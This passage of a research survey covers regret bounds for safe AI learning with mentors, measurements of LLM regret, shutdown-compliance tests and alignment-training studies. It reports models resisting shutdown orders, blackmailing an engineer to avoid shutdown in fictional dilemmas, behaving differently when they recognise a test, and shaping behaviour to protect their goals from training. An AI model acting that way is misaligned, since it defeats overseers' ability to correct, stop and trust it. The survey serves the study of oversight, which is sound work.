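Plaut, Zhu and Russell compare the AI with the mentor only in the situations the AI meets, a weakness their measure shares with external regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut and colleagues) removes this weakness by starting the mentor and the AI in the same state, running each separately for T rounds, and comparing their total rewards. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an AI that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1. Like policy regret, this measure counts the later losses of the AI that disabled its stop channel.

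Their proof shows why regret has to be subconstant in the catastrophe model. Let R be the bound on regret there, measured as a sum of added risks. Then:

1. Use the catastrophe model to measure the chance that the AI's choices take it off the course that the mentor would have followed. Over the whole run, this chance is at most R.
2. Leaving that course can cost at most 1 in every round, so the expected loss from ending up in worse states is at most T × R.
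3. Taking worse actions than the mentor would take in the same states costs at most R more.

Regret is therefore at most (T + 1) × R. This bound grows more slowly than T if R tends to zero, but it could be as large as the whole reward if R were constant.

The first step uses the fact that the algorithm never shows the AI its payoffs, so they can't affect what it does. The same run therefore satisfies the bound for every way of assigning payoffs that meets the assumptions, including one that measures the chance of staying on course.

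Regret and the number of queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), with an extra logarithmic factor in the regret. For n = 1 and a million rounds, this gives about 32,000 queries and a regret of up to 437,000, nearly half of the possible reward. After 10¹² rounds, the regret bound falls to about 3% of the possible reward. For n = 10 and a million rounds, the bound is more than seven times the possible reward.

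Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that the bounds barely improve on asking every time when n is large. They suggest giving the AI a set of examples before it starts, so it wouldn't need to ask questions across the whole space. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that irreversible mistakes don't make safe learning impossible in principle for an AI that can ask for help, even if it never sees the same state twice and nobody resets it.

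### Making catastrophes expensive

An earlier approach keeps the ordinary sum of payoffs but gives catastrophes a huge penalty. *Online Learning 2* describes Jessica Taylor's idea, which Taylor and Ryan Carey developed in two posts. The AI first explores in a phase where catastrophic choices do no harm, because it acts in a simulation or humans only evaluate its choices. It then selects one option to use in the real world. An option with reward R and probability C of catastrophe has a payoff of R − C/τ, where the risk tolerance τ may be as small as 10⁻²⁰.

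Such a penalty makes learning extremely slow. The number of exploration steps grows with the square of the range of payoffs, so τ = 10⁻²⁰ contributes a factor of 10⁴⁰. The AI would waste most of those steps on ordinary inputs, where nothing goes wrong.

In Taylor's solution, the AI draws many of its test inputs from a guess about where each option is likely to cause a catastrophe, and it caps the penalty for any one input. The guess must give every input at least 1/a of the probability that an accurate guess would. The required number of steps then depends on a instead of τ. For example, if a is 100, rewards are at most 1, and the AI aims to come within 0.1 of the best payoff, the factor in the number of steps falls from more than 10⁴² to about 1.2 million.

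Capping the loss from a refusal does no harm here, although it looked dangerous earlier. Taylor and Carey assume that at least one option never risks a catastrophe, so the best payoff is at least zero. An option within 0.1 of the best can therefore have an average penalty of at most 1.1. They set the cap high enough that any option with a larger true penalty still falls more than 0.1 short of the best, so the cap doesn't change the payoff of any option within 0.1 of the best.

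Their second model removes the separate exploration phase. In each round the AI picks an option and decides at random whether to have it checked or use it. A check reveals the option's reward and risk but earns nothing, while using the option gives no feedback. Regret and the number of checks are both of order T^(5/6), whatever the risk tolerance. For a million rounds that is about 100,000 checks, the same as for Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm with n = 1.

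A regret of 100,000 is tiny when the penalty for one refusal is 10²⁰, though it would be alarming if the penalty were 1 unit. The AI can earn at most a million in rewards over the run, so with a regret of 100,000 its expected penalties are at most 1.1 million. Dividing by 10²⁰ gives a total chance of catastrophe of at most about 10⁻¹⁴. A bound on a sum can therefore give a strong guarantee about a single catastrophe.

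The difficulty is what the AI must know beforehand. In every round, it needs an estimate of how often it should check each option. No estimate may be too low, and their total may exceed that of the ideal rates by no more than a constant factor. An AI with such estimates already knows roughly where the danger is. Taylor and Carey acknowledge that a grain of truth about every option and input may be very hard to find. They also point out that failures during exploration are no longer harmless if the AI can escape its simulation.

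### An advisor who never falls into traps

Plaut's AI tries to do nearly as well as its mentor, whereas the AI in Vanessa Kosoy's model, delegative reinforcement learning, can do much better than its advisor. Kosoy's AI may let the advisor act in its place in any round. The danger comes from traps, states that permanently reduce what the AI can achieve.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) assumes only that the advisor is sane, meaning that it never takes an action that leads into a trap and has at least some small probability of taking a nearly optimal action. Kosoy's earlier work assumed that the advisor's most likely action was always the best one.

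*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an explicit algorithm. The AI starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves.

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and plan the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list.
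3. If so, take the action. Otherwise, let the advisor act.
4. Update the probabilities after every round, and delete any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, draw a new hypothesis.

If the true hypothesis is still on the list, every action the AI takes by itself is one the advisor might have taken, and a sane advisor takes only safe actions. The main risk is that the AI deletes the true hypothesis by mistake, but a low threshold keeps this unlikely.

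The AI can outperform the advisor because it only needs to know that an action is safe, and can then learn for itself whether the action is good. If an advisor takes the best action 10% of the time and harmless but useless ones otherwise, the AI can learn to take the best one every time. An AI that always handed over control would always perform as poorly as the advisor.

Kosoy measures the length of a run by a discount factor γ, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) rounds matter. If that number is a million, regret is of order 32,000 and the AI hands over only about 32 rounds to the advisor, ignoring constants. But the constants are large, because the regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. In an example with two actions, an advisor who picks the best one at least 10% of the time, and ordinary mistakes that lose about ten rounds of reward, the AI could lose up to 28%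 of the possible reward with two hypotheses, if the unknown constant is set to 1. With ten hypotheses, the bound is more than four times the possible reward, so it guarantees nothing.

Kosoy's model also allows for "corrupt" states, in which both the advisor and the reward signal have become unreliable. An AI that has disabled its stop channel is in something like a corrupt state. A sane advisor never moves from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one, so an AI that takes only actions the advisor might take would not disable the channel.

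Kosoy concedes that this assumption is still unrealistic for humans. It also defeats her purpose of using AI to prevent catastrophes, because it requires an advisor who can already avoid all of them. She later relaxed the assumption to allow the advisor a small chance of falling into a trap or a corrupt state. Her example of something an advisor can't do alone is stopping a dangerous AI that someone else has built.

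### Pessimism and precedent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) rely on the AI's own caution for safety and use the mentor mainly to keep the AI from being useless. Their AI assigns a probability to each of a possibly infinite collection of world-models, which describe how the world might respond to its actions. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the AI is.

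1. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. For each policy, find its expected reward under the worst of these models.
3. Choose the policy for which this worst case is best.
4. Draw a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculate what the mentor would achieve. If this exceeds the AI's own worst case by more than a random margin, let the mentor act.

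Suppose the AI gives one world-model a probability of 90% and a second one 8%. A risky plan is worth 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second, while a cautious plan is worth 0.5 under both. With β = 0.85, the AI considers only the first model and picks the risky plan. With β = 0.95, it considers both and picks the cautious one.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the AI's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero. Their safety theorem applies to any event in a class the designer fixes in advance. A high enough β ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the AI never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it.

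If the event is "the system continues after a stop order", the theorem gives a guarantee that a bound on average payoff can't. It covers the AI's whole lifetime, whereas such a bound can allow more refusals as the number of rounds grows. The designer doesn't have to describe the event to the AI or know which failures to worry about. But the theorem applies only while the event has never happened. Once the mentor has ignored one forged order, the theorem no longer rules out refusals by the AI, unless the event is defined more narrowly, such as ignoring a genuine order.

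Cohen and Hutter make so few assumptions about the world that nobody can expect to calculate the AI's beliefs exactly. They hope that practical approximations will keep the same properties. Their performance results also apply only in the limit, with no estimate of how long the AI takes to approach it. Plaut and colleagues add that such results measure the AI's performance only from the states it has reached.

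### When the AI cannot model the person

The guarantees of Kosoy and of Cohen and Hutter require the truth to be among the hypotheses the AI considers. In an online discussion, Kosoy raised this objection to one of her own regret bounds, for an AI that learns what its user believes and wants. If the user's beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model, the bound doesn't apply, and the AI could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not capable enough to know that it shouldn't.

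Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm has a milder form of the same problem. If the mentor's policy isn't in the known set, Hedge may keep making mistakes. The familiarity test still limits the regret from each mistake, to about 0.0001 when n = 1 and there are a million rounds. But a million such mistakes would add up to a regret of 100, which would make the guarantee useless.

Kosoy proposed a second requirement to cover this case, which she called a bound on dangerousness. It needs a baseline policy that is fairly safe, such as doing very little and complying with shutdown, and an event S that the AI can observe. It compares two scenarios:

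- The baseline runs until S happens, and the best policy by the user's own beliefs takes over.
- The learning AI runs until S happens, and the best policy takes over from there.

Dangerousness is the expected value of the first scenario minus that of the second. Kosoy wants it to be low for every S, even if the AI's model of the user is wrong.

The handover makes dangerousness include the damage an AI does to future rewards. Suppose S happens halfway through a million rounds. The baseline earns 0.1 per round until then, and the best policy earns 1 per round afterwards, for a total of 550,000. The learning AI earns 0.5 per round before S but uses up something irreplaceable, so the best policy can then earn only 0.4 per round. Its total is 450,000, so its dangerousness is 100,000. If the baseline had run for all million rounds, it would have earned only 100,000, and the learning AI would have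 looked much better than the safe alternative.

Kosoy applied this to an attempted shutdown. The AI could comply, resist defensively by preventing the shutdown without doing permanent damage, or resist offensively by doing something irreversible to make the user stop trying. If the user's beliefs support the shutdown, offensive resistance destroys value permanently, and long defensive resistance loses value for as long as it lasts. An AI with low dangerousness would therefore comply after, at most, a short period of defensive resistance.

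A limit on dangerousness still permits some refusals. Dangerousness is a difference between two totals, so a limit of 50 units would allow an AI to refuse all 50 stop orders if each refusal lost 1 unit. The limit would rule out a refusal that lost much more than 50 units, such as one that disabled the stop channel. Ordinary regret does not capture refusals of this kind.

It isn't clear that an AI can meet the requirement. In favor, Kosoy argues that an AI can test its predictions of the user's answers on randomly chosen questions. A good record is evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's prior assumptions, and where the record is poor, the AI can fall back on the baseline. Against this, she argues that a user might change an answer after hearing a good rebuttal. The AI can't become certain that no such rebuttal exists, so the guarantee may be unachievable if a correct answer depends on hearing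 both sides of a debate.

If the requirement can be met, designers could also use systems they understand less well. An untrusted AI could propose actions along with formal proofs that the actions are safe, and the designer would have to trust only the program that checks the proofs.

### Asking and obeying

In most of these models, the AI decides when to involve the human, who answers questions or takes over only when asked. But a human sends a stop order without being asked, because she has noticed something, possibly in a round where the AI sees nothing unfamiliar and has no reason to ask.

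A designer can make stop orders part of the situation, as in the example with 50 orders, but the AI then follows the mentor's view of the order. If an operator orders a halt and the mentor would continue, the AI can continue with zero regret. This is reasonable if the mentor has authority over the operator, but dangerous if the mentor is a program or a former employee's recorded decisions.

Neither kind of help can replace the other. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who watches an AI may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. An AI that asks what to do benefits from the mentor's ordinary good habits, while an operator with a stop button has to spot the danger in time. But the operator can act on information the AI doesn't have, such as a phone call from a customer whose data is disappearing.

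The theorems also assume that the mentor is available. The abstaining learner that Plaut studied with Sarah Liaw needs no mentor, but abstaining helps only where doing nothing is safe.

Interference with the mentor is a harder problem. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, the mentor's policy is fixed and depends only on the current situation, so the AI can't deceive the mentor, wear the mentor down or cut the connection. Their algorithm would have no incentive to do so anyway, because it receives no information about payoffs and makes no plans. An AI trained to earn rewards might learn that asking questions slows it down, or that leaving out a detail gets it a favorable answer.

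Kosoy excludes such behavior by assuming that the advisor would never take part in it. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem goes further, because the unprecedented events it covers can include tampering with the mentor. A sufficiently pessimistic AI would then probably never be the first to tamper, but only if it has the intractable beliefs that the theorem requires.

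## Whether trained AI systems and human overseers satisfy such bounds

The guarantees for Hedge and for the algorithms that ask a mentor follow from exact update rules. A deployed language model usually has no such rule because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are fixed. It can learn from earlier rounds only if they appear in its context, the text it receives as input, or if its developer retrains it on them. Retraining generally uses gradient descent, which has a regret bound for convex losses. Christiano expected this bound to roughly hold for neural networks but did not prove it.

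### What a model can learn from its context

Suppose the 50 stop orders in the running example come 20,000 rounds apart, and the AI's context holds the last 10,000 rounds. By the time an order arrives, the previous one has dropped out of the context, so the AI treats every order as the first. Hedge refuses a first order half the time, so a version that forgot in this way would refuse 25 of the 50 orders in expectation, whatever its learning rate. Notes that carry over from one context to the next could prevent this if they mention the earlier orders.

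In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) studied when a model trained to predict what comes next also has low regret. In their setup, the model predicts the other party's next move from the moves so far, and the learner picks the action that does best against that prediction. If the model has learned the true distribution of moves, the learner's expected regret is at most zero. But for every such model there is a game in which an opponent can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the learner's choices are predictable.

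The learner can protect itself by giving every action some probability, and more to actions that do better against the prediction. If the model predicts each move roughly in proportion to how often it has occurred, the learner behaves much like the Hedge algorithm. Mohri and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities a model assigns to sequences of moves can give any model low regret.

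This requires a model that has access to the whole history. For some models limited to a fixed number of recent moves, no small change achieves low regret. Lengthening the window from L to L′ moves reduces regret to the order of 1/√(L′ − L) per round. With 10,000 extra moves and a constant of 1, regret is 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds, which would still allow the AI to refuse every order. Mohri and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to represent low-regret versions of simple distributions, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce them.

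### Regret in repeated decisions

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the regret of existing language models. In each round they showed a model the past losses of every action and asked for the probabilities with which to choose its next action. The instructions did not mention regret. They tested mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but also three weaker models, on losses between 0 and 10 that were random, followed a trend or rose and fell periodically.

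A finite experiment can't show how regret grows forever, so Park and colleagues fitted a curve of the form t^β to the regret after t rounds. An estimate of β below 1 suggests no-regret behavior, while at β = 1 average regret never falls. Most estimates were below 1, and some models had lower regret than standard algorithms. Results were similar in six well-known types of two-player games and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. The table gives the estimates of β for the longest runs, which lasted 500 rounds.

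| Losses | GPT-4o | Follow-the-regularized-leader |
|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform distribution | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Random, normal distribution | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Periodic | 0.28 | 0.24 |

An exponent of 0.85 means slow improvement. If regret kept growing at that rate from 500 rounds to a million, average regret would fall to about a third of its earlier level, compared with about a twentieth for an exponent of 0.60. A 500-round run is also very short for this purpose, because at the rate in the running example only about one such run in 40 would contain a stop order.

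A regret bound must hold for every sequence of losses, and Park and colleagues found two sequences on which they could not rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, the better action alternated and the losses were somewhat noisy. GPT-4 had recognized the pattern and done well when there was no noise. In the second, whichever action the model had just given the higher probability received a loss of 10, and the other action received a loss of 0.

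In the second test, the two losses add up to 10 in every round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average. A model that always gives its preferred action a probability of 90% loses 9 per round, so its regret grows by at least 4 per round on average. It can avoid this only by keeping its probabilities close to 50–50. An attacker who could see an AI's probabilities and forge stop orders might exploit the same overconfidence.

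The form of the history also mattered. In another test, the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 had lower regret than the standard algorithms when it saw every past loss, and much higher regret when it saw only the totals. An agent that condenses its history to fit its context could lose useful information in the same way.

### Training models to have less regret

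Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, tried to improve these results by training. They had a model work through the same decision problem several times, trained it on the runs with the lowest regret, including its written reasoning, and then repeated the process. They used this method on GPT-4o mini and three smaller models. Runs lasted at most 25 rounds in training and up to 100 in testing.

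The gains were modest in the hardest setting, a bandit problem in which the payoffs drift. Regret there compares the model with the best action in each round, a stricter standard than external regret. Over 100 rounds with three actions, training lowered the growth exponent of GPT-4o mini's regret from 0.96 to 0.91. No algorithm can guarantee an exponent below about 0.83 when payoffs drift this much, so the model had limited room to improve. But the share of runs in which it failed to choose the best action at the end rose from 18% to 22% after training.

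Some runs were also much worse than the average. With full feedback and uniformly distributed payoffs, the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 had an average regret of 28 over 50 rounds, and its worst run out of 50 had a regret of 227. Training reduced these figures to 12 and 122, so the worst run was still about ten times the average. In bandit problems with stable payoffs, Park and colleagues reported lower exponents for three models. Their tests of whether final regret had fallen gave p-values of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.09, which is weak evidence that it had.

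*When Greedy Wins* (2025) notes that a risky policy can do better on average even if it sometimes fails catastrophically, so it also examines how often a model permanently stops choosing the best action. Many language models are prone to this because they settle too early on whatever has worked so far. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) describe a second weakness, which they call the knowing-doing gap, where a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't act on it.

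Larger models do not consistently achieve lower regret. In *TextBandit* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 quickly reduced its regret, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that 8-billion-parameter models explored too little, and that a 14-billion-parameter model performed about as well as one with 32 billion. It also concludes that a model's existing associations with words bias its exploration. A model that starts out complying with stop orders is safe for as long as it never tries refusing, but one that starts out refusing may be equally slow to try complying.

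Research on games gives mixed evidence about whether models adapt to other players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) measures how many steps of "they think that I think" a model works through. Larger models reason more steps ahead and play closer to equilibrium. Within a repeated game, though, a model keeps to the same depth of reasoning, while a learner might be expected to adjust it to its opponent. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents that reason about the history can eventually reach Nash equilibrium play in infinitely repeated games, and tests this in five games. This offers little assurance about a stop order that arrives early, before play has reached equilibrium, and the equilibrium may be a bad one.

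*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) still describes regret minimization as unsolved for current language models, and proposes training on swap regret directly. Much of the evidence comes from small models or from models released in 2024. Frontier models have improved enormously since then and may well score better on the same tests, but the tests cover only a sample of loss sequences, and a regret bound has to hold for all of them.

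### Estimating what people are minimizing

Researchers who study people also often can't calculate a person's regret, because they don't know what the person wants. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) instead used an assumption about regret to infer how much advertisers value the ad space they bid for in Microsoft's search auctions. Economists usually infer such values from bids by assuming that the bidders have reached a Nash equilibrium. Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that bidders learn well enough to have no regret, which doesn't require their bids to settle.

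Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, applied the method to bidders in an experiment. For each possible value from 1 to 60, they calculated how much regret a bidder with that value would have had over the whole series of auctions, and they took the value with the least regret as their estimate.

The same method could estimate how much an overseer cares about an AI's misbehavior. Suppose she checks the AI in 600 of 1,000 rounds and trusts it in the other 400. The AI tries to misbehave in 30 rounds, including 12 in which she doesn't check. If each check adds 1 to her loss and each undetected case adds h, her total loss is 600 + 12h. Her loss would have been 1,000 if she had always checked and 30h if she had always trusted the AI.

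| Assumed cost of one undetected case, h | Her cost | Best fixed action | Her regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 840 | always trust, 600 | 240 |
| 33.3 | 1,000 | either, 1,000 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,200 | always check, 1,000 | 200 |

The method would imply that she considers one undetected case about 33 times as bad as the effort of a check. But this estimate assumes that she has low regret, so it can't also be evidence that she does. If she considers each case 50 times as bad and skips checks because she is tired, the method would wrongly attribute the skipped checks to a lack of concern. A researcher could separate fatigue from lack of concern by running an experiment that sets how bad an undetected case is relative to the effort of a check.

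Neither auction study measured people who supervise AI, and there are reasons to expect overseers to do worse than bidders. An advertiser bids in many auctions and can see what the bids achieve. An overseer may encounter serious misbehavior only a few times, and if she trusted the AI in those rounds, she may never learn that it misbehaved.

### Tests with a shutdown order

Low regret in numerical games is only indirect evidence of whether a model will obey stop orders, so researchers have also tested compliance directly. In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave models a series of questions. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a question would run a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. They concluded that resistance may arise in some leading systems in some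 situations, and may be difficult to eliminate.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) interprets the same results more cautiously, noting that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates three claims: that some current systems resist in some situations, that some future systems probably will, and that future systems will resist when doing so leads to an existential catastrophe. The experiment is most relevant to the first claim. Continuing to answer questions does little harm, and a model that keeps answering might still stop if it understood that people would otherwise get hurt.

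Such a trial measures a model's starting point for learning, because it contains only one order and no later round in which the model could do better. The result is comparable to Hedge's initial weights, which can matter more than everything Hedge learns afterwards.

A model that refuses no orders in a series of trials may still have a refusal rate above zero. If it refuses each order independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no refusals in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest refusal rate compatible with the test at 95% confidence.

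| Trials, all without a refusal | Upper limit per order | Upper limit on the chance of at least one refusal in 50 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.15% |

A developer would need about 15,000 trials without a refusal to bring the limit for 50 orders below 1%. A single refusal in 1,000 trials raises that limit from 14% to 21%.

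These limits assume independent trials. Suppose a developer writes 20 scenarios and runs each 50 times, and the scenario alone determines whether the model refuses. The 1,000 trials provide only 20 independent observations, and up to 14% of all scenarios could lead to a refusal. If the 50 orders after deployment came in 50 new scenarios, the upper limit on the chance of at least one refusal would be 99.9%.

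The model must also behave in deployment as it did in the test. OpenAI describes training runs in which models reasoned elaborately about whether they were in a test and what it rewarded. By the end of training aimed at capabilities, it was sometimes hard to tell whether a model believed it was in an alignment test. A model can also recognize a test but misjudge what the testers want. For example, in a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, it may conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction.

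A test can be nearly worthless if a model behaves even slightly differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of tests and always complies in those, but refuses 2% of the orders it believes are real. A developer who ran 1,000 trials would have about an 82% chance of seeing no refusals. After deployment, when the model believes every order is real, the chance of at least one refusal in 50 orders would be about 64%.

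### When training shapes more than the current round

External regret treats each round's loss as the result of that round's action. But a model in training could choose actions to influence how training changes it. According to *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a LessWrong post, there is evidence that models sometimes consider how their behavior will affect future checkpoints, the versions saved later in training. Some models describe those checkpoints as their future selves. A model that reasoned this way to protect its goals from training could preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

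Suppose a model complies with 10,000 stop orders in training because it expects that a refusal would lead its developers to change it. It has no regret on those rounds, so training has nothing to correct. Once the model believes that training is over, it no longer has that reason to comply.

Models can also fail without any such strategy. The LessWrong post distinguishes between a model's ability to explain an action's consequences and the influence of those consequences on what it does. After a long effort to get past an obstacle, a model may give the consequences little weight even though it could describe them correctly if asked. This resembles the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues report, and it makes a model's statement that it would comply poor evidence that it will.

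### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation in which it might receive a stop order, so they rely on good behavior carrying over to new ones. Whether it does seems to depend heavily on what the training contains.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) addressed a failure in Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Most of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools an agent uses. The researchers tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

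| Training data | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| No additional alignment training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with examples of good behavior | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the examples | about 3% |
| The same method with about three times as much data | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right action in very similar situations removed only a third of the misbehavior. Examples that also explained the reasons worked much better. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this difference.

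Other training carried over surprisingly well. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The model never had to act in the dilemma, yet it improved as much as it did when trained on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better in the audits. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

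These are large improvements, but a low rate can still be too high for rare and irreversible decisions. If a model misbehaved independently in 1% of such dilemmas, it would have about a 39% chance of misbehaving at least once in 50 of them. A model would probably misbehave less often when given ordinary stop orders than in dilemmas written to provoke it. But some of the good behavior seems to depend on incidental details. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which could matter to a company that sells the model under its own brand.

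Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests does not guarantee safety in all situations, and that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions. They also do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that what a model learns before alignment training also matters. They first trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models that then had identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had described. Two models could therefore learn from the same examples of compliance with stop orders and still respond differently to an order unlike any of them.
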